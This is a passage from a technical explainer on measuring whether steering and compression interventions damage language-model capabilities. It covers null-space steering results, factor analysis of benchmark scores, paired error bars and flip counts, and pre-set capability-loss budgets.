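In two dimensions, suppose harmless prompts give activations such as (5, 0) and (3, 0), which lie along the first axis. The second axis is then their *null space*, the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. P deletes the first coordinate, so it turns (5, 0) into (0, 0), and the steering vector is zero. P turns a harmful prompt's activation of (4, 2) into (0, 2), which W can map to the refusal vector. The null-space constraint controls when steering occurs, and the refusal vector can point in any direction.

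Real activations don't divide cleanly into used and unused directions. Sheng and colleagues collected activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and treated the 60% of directions with the least activity as unused. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the other 40% held between 96% and 99% of the squared length of activations from harmless test prompts, depending on the layer. Because the small remainder lay in the directions treated as unused, harmless prompts still receive some steering.

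On GSM8K the method did much better than its alternatives. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CAST is an earlier method that adds a fixed vector only when a prompt's activation crosses a threshold:

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 81 | 65 | 0 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 96 | 1 | 0 | 95 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 79 | 0 | 0 | 79 |

Sheng and colleagues examined the Llama model under CAST and found that most maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them. CAST's zeros therefore don't show that the models lost the ability to do arithmetic. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also reports that earlier steering methods harmed mathematics most. AlphaSteer's own scores come from a sample of 100 questions, so each question is worth a full point, and the method could have lowered the score by a few points without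 the test detecting it.

By contrast, Hao and colleagues report 49% on GSM8K for the same unmodified Qwen model that scores 96% here. A gap that large must come mainly from how they ran or graded the test, which is one more reason to suspect that some of their gains come from how the answers are presented.

### The choice of reference data

AlphaSteer protects a prompt only if its reference prompts use similar directions. Its 14,000 reference prompts included 900 competition maths problems, so its good GSM8K scores might have depended on those. When Sheng and colleagues removed them and repeated the test, the GSM8K score stayed at 84% for Llama and fell by one point for Gemma and four for Qwen. This suggests that the other prompts already covered most of the directions that maths problems use.

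Reducing the whole set did more harm. With 3,000 reference prompts, the Llama model's GSM8K score fell from 84% to 78%, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 46% to 37%. The model also answered fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, dropping from 91% to 58%. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in models that take images as well as text, where benchmark scores rose steadily with the number of harmless reference examples.

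Researchers also have to choose how many directions to count as unused. When Sheng and colleagues raised the share of directions counted as unused from 60% to 90%, the GSM8K score fell from 84% to 78%. At 99% it fell to 33%, because the method could then trigger refusals along directions the model uses for ordinary prompts.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to AlphaSteer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) compared how much toxicity remained in the text of three models after steering. Each method could reduce a model's MMLU score by at most 3%, with a similar limit on how much worse the model could become at predicting Wikipedia text. AlphaSteer left 11.4%, 6.9% and 16.3% toxicity. Adding a fixed vector left 13.7%, 4.5% and 14.2%, beating AlphaSteer on two of the three models. The paper's own method, which adjusts the strength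 of that vector for each token, left 8.6%, 3.5% and 9.8%.

They argue that AlphaSteer has too many parameters to learn from little data, and their training data had only 32 toxic sentences and 64 others. The comparison is therefore a fair reason for caution with small datasets, but it doesn't show how the methods would rank with the thousands of prompts that AlphaSteer originally used.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer and three other steering methods on prompts closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless. For each harmful prompt, they generated ten harmless neighbours, half with the same structure and half with the same alarming words in an innocent question. They found that a model's MMLU score could stay nearly unchanged while the model refused many of these neighbours. A null space estimated from everyday requests is most likely to fail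 on prompts like these, because they resemble both the prompts to protect and the prompts to refuse.

### What internal measures are good for

None of these methods replaces a battery. Sun and colleagues say that their guarantee is local, covers only the reference losses they chose, and doesn't ensure that the model keeps its other abilities. They ran benchmarks to check those abilities, as did the other researchers cited in this section. Only a test that doesn't depend on the internal measure can reveal a failure of that measure.

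Internal measures do have two advantages: they take little compute, and researchers can use them to shape an intervention before running it. A benchmark score can show that a vector did damage but not how to change the vector, whereas a projection formula gives the change directly.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, offer a good example of both. If c is the change that steering makes to an activation, and h is an activation that the model produces on ordinary text, their damage score is the average of

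(h·c)²

over many such activations. A change along a direction that ordinary text uses heavily gets a high score, and because the terms are squares, positive and negative effects can't cancel. Researchers can compute the averages once for a model and reuse them for any change. AlphaSteer finds its unused directions from averages of the same kind, taken over harmless prompts.

In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the damage score had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But any measure that grows with the dose will tend to correlate with accuracy when the dose varies, so this result alone doesn't show how much the weighting by direction adds.

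More usefully, the damage score can guide the design of an intervention. Many changes bring an activation equally close to a target direction, and Nguyen and colleagues search among them for the one with the lowest damage score. At the same steering effect, this gave up to 20% better accuracy than the usual method of adding a vector, and it added only about 1–4% overhead to running the model.

The score can also miss the loss of a rare skill, because it weights each direction by how strongly ordinary text uses it. A direction that matters only for reading chess notation, for example, counts for very little, so a change could wipe out that skill and barely affect the score. Researchers can reduce this risk by adding examples of the skill to the reference text, if they think of it beforehand.

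## If one factor explains most scores across models, why run several benchmarks?

The factor describes how separately trained models differ from each other. Models that do well on MMLU usually do well on GSM8K, and a single number per model predicts much of a long list of scores. But an intervention changes one model, perhaps in a way that resembles none of those differences, so the pattern across models is a poor guide to what the intervention has damaged.

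### How one number can summarize several scores

Here are invented scores for five models on two benchmarks:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 80 |

Both columns average 60. Measured from that average, the GSM8K scores are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MMLU scores are −10, −20, 0, 10 and 20. To get the correlation, multiply each model's two differences, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

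(200 + 200 + 0 + 100 + 400) / √(1,000 × 1,000) = 0.9

On a graph with one benchmark on each axis, the models lie close to a diagonal line. *Principal component analysis* finds the line along which the models are most spread out, which here is that diagonal. A model's position along it depends on the sum of its two scores. The second component runs at right angles to the first and depends on the difference between the scores. The models' squared distances from the average add up to 2,000, of which 1,900 lie along the diagonal, so the first component "explains" 95% of the variation. For two benchmarks with equal spread and a positive correlation r, that share is always

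(1 + r) / 2

For n benchmarks with equal spread and an average correlation of r, the share is at least (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

*Factor analysis* starts from an assumption about where scores come from. If z is model j's score on benchmark i, rescaled so that all benchmarks have the same average and spread, then

zᵢⱼ = λᵢfⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here f is the model's standing on the hidden factor, λ is the benchmark's *loading* (how strongly its scores follow the factor), and e is whatever is particular to that benchmark. Each additional factor adds another term. Principal component analysis has no e, so quirks such as a confusing answer format get mixed into the components. The choice of method can change the result a lot. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, report that one dimension explains 75% of the variation in models' scores on eight Danish tests according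 to principal component analysis, and 95% according to factor analysis.

### One factor or several?

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains, which is 89% for GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

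Those 10 benchmarks include none of the four in the usual battery. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes all four, plus four others, across 77 models without chat training. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

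An earlier analysis seems to contradict the single-factor finding. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that the models' abilities reflect three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text). The largest factor explained 33% of the variation, and the three together explained 82%.

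The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above a first principal component would have explained at least 58% of the variation. Burnell and colleagues instead used a method that spreads the variation over several factors, each matching a distinct group of tasks, and allows those factors to correlate. Their factor model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with only 29 language models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced nearly the same groups.

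The number of factors to keep is partly a judgement. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) keeps three. One factor explains almost 70% of the variation in its data, but up to three explain more than factors from random data would.

The first factor's share also depends on which models are in the sample. In the invented table, leaving out the two strongest models, D and E, lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. These samples had only eight and four models respectively, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

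### Does the factor just stand for model size?

Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a sample that mixes small and large models will show correlated scores even if the abilities have nothing else in common. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the supposed general factor is largely a stand-in for size. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share, and the logarithm of model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

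His alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, lets a language model's size influence each capability directly and replaces the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and flattens near 100%. Three factors then replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first is mainly associated with counting and simple parsing, the second with tasks such as recognizing sarcasm, and the third with keeping track of many steps, an ability found mostly in the largest models.

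These results don't show that size was responsible for the dominant factor. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without including size, he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have split up the factor. When he statistically removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. His model also predicted scores on left-out tasks somewhat better than Ruan and colleagues' method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

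The number of parameters is a crude measure of scale, however, because developers train some small models on far more text than others. Ruan and colleagues instead used training compute, the total amount of calculation in training. They found that within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Training compute probably accounts for more of the factor than parameter count alone, though perhaps not all of it.

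### Variation between models and change within one

Kearns notes that his data are purely observational and suggests that later work should intervene on models. A preservation check does this. The baseline and the altered model usually have the same size and original training data, which are the likely causes of the factor, so those causes can't explain a change in scores between the two runs.

Hand strength is a similar case. People with a strong left hand usually have a strong right hand, because both depend on build, age and exercise. But breaking the right wrist weakens only the right hand.

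An intervention can change a model's scores in a different pattern from the one seen across models. Suppose researchers steer model D, one of the invented models, and its GSM8K score falls from 70 to 60 while its MMLU score stays at 70. Across the five invented models, a GSM8K score that is 10 points lower goes with an MMLU score that is 9 points lower on average, so someone who ran only GSM8K would guess that MMLU had fallen to 61. Someone who ran only MMLU would conclude that the steering did no harm.

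The change's squared length splits equally between the first and second components, even though the second accounted for only 5% of the variation between models.

A higher correlation wouldn't have ruled this out. If the same steering took 10 points off GSM8K in all five models and left MMLU scores unchanged, the GSM8K average would fall to 50, but each model's difference from the average would stay the same. The correlation would still be 0.9, and the first component would still explain 95% of the variation. Correlations across models therefore don't limit how unevenly an intervention can affect two benchmarks.

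Correlations between real benchmarks can be this high. Across the models that Burnell and colleagues studied, GSM8K scores correlated at 0.92 with TruthfulQA scores and at 0.85 with MMLU scores. Two models far outscored the rest on reasoning, which probably inflates these figures. Even so, the correlation with TruthfulQA would have poorly predicted the effect of the intervention by Arditi and colleagues, which lowered TruthfulQA scores but hardly changed most others.

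The same data include something close to a before-and-after comparison. Four of the 29 models are GPT-3 models of different sizes, and the sample also has versions of each that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. Subtracting the original model's factor scores from those of its instruction-trained counterpart gives these changes, in units of roughly one standard deviation across the 29 models:

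| GPT-3 model | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +0.20 | −3.49 | +0.03 |
| Babbage | +0.18 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
| Curie | +0.15 | −1.09 | −0.05 |
| Davinci (version 002) | +0.35 | +0.32 | +3.13 |

Among the 29 models, those that are better at comprehension tend to be better at language modelling (the correlation is 0.43). But in the three smaller pairs of models with and without instruction training, the two abilities moved in opposite directions. Davinci, the largest model, gained a great deal in reasoning and lost nothing in language modelling. Instruction training may not have caused all of these changes, because the paired models may differ in other ways, but the changes don't follow the pattern across all 29 models. Burnell and colleagues warn that a change which improves one ability might impair another.

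Changes can be uneven within a single benchmark too. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of Llama and Qwen models on the same questions. Most questions showed no reliable change, often because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Among the rest, the newer version did much better on some and much worse on others, and these changes mostly cancelled out, leaving a small overall gain.

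The general factor may still have a single cause. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical factor, which only summarizes correlations, from a causal one, a single capacity that all the tests draw on. If models have such a capacity and an intervention damages it, every score should fall, and one benchmark would be enough to detect the damage. But the intervention might instead damage something that only arithmetic depends on. Researchers don't know in advance which will happen, and they can't work it out afterwards from a single score.

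### When the factor helps

Factor analysis is more useful for choosing benchmarks than for replacing them. Burnell and colleagues suggest building shorter test suites with a few tasks for each broad ability. In their analysis, GSM8K and TruthfulQA belong to the reasoning factor, and MMLU belongs partly to reasoning and partly to comprehension. None of the usual four tests belongs to the language-modelling factor, on which the three smaller GPT-3 models lost so much. An easy remedy is to measure how well the altered model predicts ordinary text, as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

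Correlations can also point to benchmarks that researchers could drop. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between OlympiadBench and OmniMath, so the two rank models in almost exactly the same order. Both consist of competition-level maths problems, so most interventions that lower scores on one should lower scores on the other, and running both adds little. The 0.92 correlation between GSM8K and TruthfulQA doesn't justify dropping either, because they test very different things. For a preservation check, two benchmarks are redundant only if they require the same abilities and the same kind of answer.

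Someone comparing newly released models can use the factor to avoid a lot of testing. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering about a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model capture most of the pattern in these scores. Given a model's results on five benchmarks, they could predict its known scores with a median error of 3.93 points, which includes the five given scores as zero errors.

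That is accurate enough to show roughly where a new model stands, but not to check an intervention. The largest MMLU loss that Bhandari and colleagues found when steering personality traits was 2.21 points, well within the typical error. The predictions also assume that the model follows the usual pattern across models, which an intervention may disrupt. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that predictable scores don't make a benchmark unnecessary, because running it can still show where a model fails.

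Changes in scores would be a better guide than the scores themselves. Researchers could apply many different interventions to one model, record how much each benchmark score changes from the baseline, and run the factor analysis on those changes. Burnell and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose testing ablated versions of models to get more data. If scores on two benchmarks nearly always fell by similar amounts, researchers could drop one of the benchmarks with some confidence, regardless of how strongly the two correlate across separately trained models.

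## How large must a drop be before it counts as damage?

Whether a drop counts as damage depends on the number of questions, how many answers changed, and how much loss the researchers decided beforehand to accept. A 1-point drop on 1,500 questions can easily be chance. With about 20,000 questions, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, detected a 0.3-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

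### Flips

A *flip* is a question whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after the intervention. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) proposed counting flips because compressed models can match the original's accuracy and still answer many questions differently. The number of flips also determines how precisely a study can measure a change in accuracy.

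To see why, give each question a score of −1 if its answer went from right to wrong, +1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if it stayed right or stayed wrong. The average of these scores is the change in accuracy. If a share b of the questions turned wrong and a share c turned right, the average is c − b. Squaring turns every flip into 1, so the average squared score is b + c, the flip rate. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

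variance = (b + c) − (c − b)²

The standard error of the change, over n questions, is therefore

SE = √( [(b + c) − (c − b)²] / n )

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured change. The term (c − b)² is usually tiny, so the standard error is close to √(flip rate / n).

Suppose steering changes 5% of a model's answers on 1,500 questions from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 1 point. The variance of the per-question change in score is 0.09 − 0.0001 = 0.0899, and the standard error is √(0.0899 / 1,500) = 0.0077, or 0.77 points. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −2.5 to +0.5 points, so steering may have lowered accuracy by 2.5 points or raised it slightly.

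This interval treats the 1,500 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, as Miller (2024) suggests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It describes how much the result might have differed with a different 1,500 questions from that pool.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which uses only the flips. If the intervention did no net harm, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. In the example, 75 of the 135 flips were losses. A fair coin lands heads at least 75 times in 135 tosses about 11% of the time, so this result isn't strong evidence of damage.

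Questions that never flip add nothing to this test. Kübler and colleagues ran a Llama model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with a little randomness in its answers, and 5,604 questions had the same result every time. They suggest leaving such questions out when the only aim is to detect degradation.

### Why the two runs must be paired

A common mistake is to calculate a margin of error for each run and combine the two as if different questions had been drawn for each. Say the model in the example scored 65% before steering and 64% after. The standard error would then be

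√( (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 1,500 ) = 0.0175

which gives an interval of about 3.4 points either way instead of 1.5. To reach the same precision with independent samples, the researchers would need about 7,600 questions per run.

The paired interval is narrower because both runs find mostly the same questions easy and the same questions hard. Miller writes the relationship as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

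where the covariance measures how far the two sets of results rise and fall together. An altered model usually agrees with its own baseline on most questions, so the covariance is large. Using it costs nothing except keeping the result for each question.

The usual software, the LM Evaluation Harness, reports a standard error for each run separately, which makes it easy to treat the runs as independent by mistake. This can hide real damage. Kübler and colleagues tested, among other changes, storing part of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's working memory at 8-bit precision. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. That drop is clearly larger than the paired margin of about 0.37 points, but it would have looked like noise if the runs had been treated as independent, which gives a margin of about 0.86 points.

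Pairing doesn't help with questions that come in groups, such as several questions on one reading passage or the same maths problem in ten languages. A model that gets one question in a group wrong is likely to get the others wrong too, so there are fewer independent observations than questions. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score.

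### Small tests and unstable answers

GSM8K is slow to run because the model has to write out every solution, so researchers often use a small sample. Raj tested steered models on only 64 of its problems. If steering flips 20% of the answers between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(0.2 / 64) = 0.056, and the 95% interval extends about 11 percentage points either way.

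Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula makes error bars too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Suppose an intervention flips about 20% of the answers on a 64-question test, with 10 going from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 11 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, the normal approximation behind the formula would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, a probability of about 5%. An exact calculation gives 9%.

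A model that samples its answers at random can produce a flip rate of 20% with no intervention at all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) ran an unmodified model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems, and the model solved nine of them in only one of the two runs.

Turning off the randomness reduces this noise but doesn't always remove it. Computers round when they add long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the model's choice between two nearly tied options. Kübler and colleagues reran one unchanged Llama model with the same command, then with different software, on one processor instead of eight, and on older hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped, and the score on one of the six benchmarks moved by half a point.

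Random flips go both ways, so they widen the interval without biasing it, and the formula already includes them. A second baseline run is still useful because it shows how many answers flip without the intervention. When answers are sampled, researchers can also run each question several times and average the scores. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third, and four cut it by half.

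### Why "no significant drop" doesn't show preservation

In the 1,500-question example, the interval includes zero, so a paper could truthfully report no significant drop. But it also includes a loss of 2 points. A result of no significant drop is weak evidence that the intervention preserved the model's capabilities unless the test could have detected the damage.

If the pass mark is "no significant drop", a poor test makes it easier to pass because it is less likely to detect damage. On 64 GSM8K problems, with 13 answers changing between right and wrong, an intervention could lower accuracy by 11 points and still pass.

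A *capability-loss budget* removes this incentive. Before the experiment, the researchers fix the largest drop they will accept, and the intervention passes only if the whole interval stays within that limit. An interval from −2.5 to +0.5 passes a 3-point budget because its lower end is a loss of only 2.5 points. It fails a 1-point budget because the data don't rule out a larger loss, though the true loss may still be under 1 point. A smaller test now makes passing harder because it widens the interval.

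The two standards can also disagree in the other direction. The 0.3-point drop in the 70-billion-parameter model was statistically significant, with an interval from roughly −0.6 to just below zero, but it is well within a 1-point budget. With enough questions, almost any intervention will cause a statistically significant change, so the change should then be judged by its size.

Statistics can't determine how large a drop is acceptable, so researchers have to choose a threshold. Kaplan, who had a language model rate answers on a seven-point scale, chose 0.3 rating points beforehand as the smallest difference of practical interest. The threshold should take account of guessing, which scores about 25% on a four-option test. A 3-point loss on such a test is therefore more serious for a model that starts at 35% than for one that starts at 65%.

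Few published comparisons set a limit below which a difference counts as negligible. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims from papers, model cards and vendors that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found none for which such a limit had been set in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. In about 70% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data could neither show a difference nor rule out one of 2 points or more.

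### How many questions a budget needs

The required number of questions follows from the standard error. Singh uses a 90% interval, whose lower end lies 1.645 standard errors below the measured change. If the true change is zero, the measured change has an 80% chance of falling no more than 0.842 standard errors below it. The budget m therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors wide, which gives

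n = 6.18 × flip rate / m²

Halving the budget quadruples the number of questions needed. At a flip rate of 14%, which is typical for compressed models on MMLU in Singh's data, a 3-point budget requires 962 questions, a 2-point budget 2,164, and a 1-point budget 8,656. The formula doesn't include the benchmark's difficulty.

Turned around, the formula gives the highest flip rate at which a full benchmark can support a given budget:

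| Benchmark | Questions | 1-point budget | 2-point budget | 3-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.9% | 7.6% | 17% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 23% | 91% | any |

A 1-point tolerance is therefore close to meaningless on ARC-Challenge or GSM8K alone, because testing it requires a flip rate of about 2% or less, and Kübler and colleagues saw rates like that without changing the model. These figures also assume the most favourable case, in which the intervention does no harm. If it lowers the score by 1 point, a 3-point tolerance leaves only 2 points of room, and the test needs more than twice as many questions.

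### Choosing a steering strength under a budget

Raj's November 2026 study uses budgets to decide how strongly to steer. He tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including flattery, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases.

For each behaviour, Raj divided the example questions into three parts. He built the steering vectors from one part and used another to choose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, ignoring capabilities at this stage.

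To choose the strength, he then tried up to four nonzero strengths in each direction and measured how each one changed accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. These three are the *protected benchmarks*, meaning the ones he consulted when making this choice. He calculated the lower confidence bound of the change on each benchmark and kept the worst of the three. A strength was allowed if this worst bound was within the budget, and he took the allowed strength with the largest effect on the behaviour. If no allowed strength was useful, he left the model unsteered. He did this separately for budgets of 1, 3 and 5 points.

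Finally, he froze every choice and retested it on new questions: 1,500 each for MMLU and HellaSwag, 1,172 for ARC-Challenge, and the third part of the behaviour examples. An intervention survived if it still moved the behaviour in the intended direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and if the lower bounds on all three benchmarks were still within the budget. A failure never led to a new choice. The results of Raj were:

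| Budget | Cases steered, of 56 | Passed both retests | Joint survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The percentages leave out the cases where Raj chose not to steer. The 1-point budget produced a working intervention in only 16% of all 56 cases. Survival won't necessarily keep rising as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows stronger steering, which does more harm.

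With a budget of 1 point for capability loss, 23 of the 24 interventions kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget. Raj cautions that this low figure may partly reflect the uncertainty of a finite test rather than real losses.

A rough calculation supports him. If an intervention does no net harm but flips 2% of answers, the lower end of the 95% interval for its change in accuracy stays above −1 point about 78% of the time on 1,500 questions and about 68% of the time on 1,172. If the three benchmarks are independent, the intervention passes all of them 41% of the time. Harmless interventions of this kind would therefore produce about nine passes in 24.

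The 3-point result is only somewhat less ambiguous. The same harmless intervention would pass nearly every time, whereas 11 of Raj's 55 failed on capabilities. But if 10% of answers flipped, a harmless intervention would pass only about 82% of the time, close to the 80% of Raj's that passed. Some of the failures probably reflect real damage, since the procedure selects the strongest steering that the budget allows. Flip rates would help distinguish these from noise, and Singh recommends publishing them with every change in accuracy.

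### The worst benchmark or the average?

Raj applied the budget to whichever benchmark dropped most, because that benchmark differed between models. It was often MMLU in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and often HellaSwag in the other three, so a budget on either one alone would have missed many of the losses.

FaithSteer-BENCH, the test suite by Ding and colleagues, instead passes a steering method if its average change over four benchmarks is no worse than −2 points. The benchmarks are MMLU, RACE (reading exams), OpenBookQA (school science) and GLUE (a set of language tasks). When they steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on refusal, with the same method that Raj uses, the changes were 0 on RACE, −2 on MMLU, −1 on OpenBookQA and −4 on GLUE. The average was −1.75, so the method passed, but it would have failed if the 2-point limit had applied to the worst benchmark, GLUE.

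Gains on one benchmark can also offset losses on others. In another of their experiments, which steered a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on its preference for immediate rewards, RACE and OpenBookQA each fell by 5 points and GLUE by 2, but MMLU rose by 6. The mean change was −1.5, again within the limit. When the limit applies to the average of four benchmarks, any one of them can fall by four times the limit if the others hold steady, or further if they improve.

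The advantage of an average is its precision. If four benchmarks each have a standard error of 0.77 points, their mean has a standard error of about 0.39. A loss of 1 point on all four would show clearly in the mean, though it might not be significant on any one benchmark. Ding and colleagues don't make full use of this precision, because they compare the measured mean with their limit without accounting for the mean's uncertainty.

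Pooling all the questions into one test gives longer benchmarks more weight than averaging the scores does. In a pool of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, 85% of the questions come from MMLU and 8% from GSM8K, so a 10-point fall on GSM8K would lower the pooled accuracy by only 0.8 points.

Kübler and colleagues found in simulations that the pooled test was best at detecting damage that affected every benchmark, while a test on the largest standardized drop was best at detecting damage to only one. The performance of a third method, which combines the probabilities from the separate benchmarks, fell between the two. They run all three tests and report damage if any of them detects it.

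For a preservation check, limiting the largest drop on any single benchmark is safer than limiting the average drop, because a better MMLU score doesn't help someone who needs arithmetic. Researchers can also report the average to catch small losses spread across the battery.

### Many tests, and tuning on the test

Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If researchers test four benchmarks separately at the 5% level, a harmless intervention has a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of showing a significant drop on at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each benchmark is tested at the 1.25% level.

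Kübler and colleagues tested an 8-bit version of the smaller Llama model that lost only 0.11 points overall. The pooled test detected no damage, but the test on the largest drop gave a p-value of 1.4%. On its own, that result would suggest damage to one ability. But they ran three tests on each of 13 compressed or otherwise altered models, and a few p-values that low are unsurprising among 39 results.

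Comparing several interventions with each other increases the number of tests faster, since six versions of a model make 15 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends a single statistical model of all the results, which accounts for both the pairing of results and the number of comparisons.

This correction isn't needed when an intervention must stay within the budget on every benchmark. If its true drop on GSM8K exceeds the budget, it can pass only by luck on GSM8K, and adding MMLU to the battery doesn't improve its odds. Adding benchmarks does make harmless interventions more likely to fail, because they have to pass every test, as in the 41% calculation.

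Trying many interventions and reporting one that passed increases the risk of a false pass. If 20 settings each have a true loss exactly equal to the maximum allowed, each has a 2.5% chance of passing a test based on a 95% interval. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

The same problem arises when researchers tune an intervention on the benchmarks they report. Scores depend partly on luck, so choosing the setting with the best scores favors lucky ones, and the luck doesn't carry over to new questions. In Raj's study, all 24 interventions chosen under the 1-point budget met it on the questions used to choose them, but 15 exceeded it on new questions.

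The effects on behaviour hardly shrank on new questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the strength and 0.124 on new ones. The differences between strengths were probably large compared with the noise, so luck had little influence on which strength had the largest effect. Capability changes were small, and many were probably so close to the limit that noise determined whether they passed.

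Keeping the capability benchmarks out of the tuning also avoids the bias. Ding and colleagues chose each strength only for its effect on behaviour, so selection didn't inflate their capability scores. But this procedure can select a damaging strength when a slightly weaker one would have worked almost as well.

Testing on fresh questions still doesn't account for chance variation in how the intervention was made. Singh compressed models with two methods that each use a small sample of text to set the compressed weights, and repeated this with five different samples. In five of eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the sample. A steering vector depends on its example prompts in a similar way, so a claim about the steering method requires building several vectors.

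## What does it mean when one benchmark falls and the others hold?

When only one benchmark falls, the model may have lost an ability that the other tests don't require. The intervention may instead have changed a behaviour that the benchmark happens to measure, or changed how the model writes its answers, so that the scoring program misreads them. In published checks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K have each fallen while the other benchmarks held, usually for different reasons.

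### TruthfulQA and refusal

Arditi and colleagues ran the battery on 13 chat models before and after an intervention on refusal, the behaviour of declining a request. For the largest model in each of five families, the scores changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
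| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K move by at most 1.5 points, and seven of those 15 changes are gains. TruthfulQA falls every time.

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. A 1-point fall on 817 questions would mean little in a single model, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the models were independent, all 13 would fall about once in 8,192 tries. Models from the same family aren't independent, so the real odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation.

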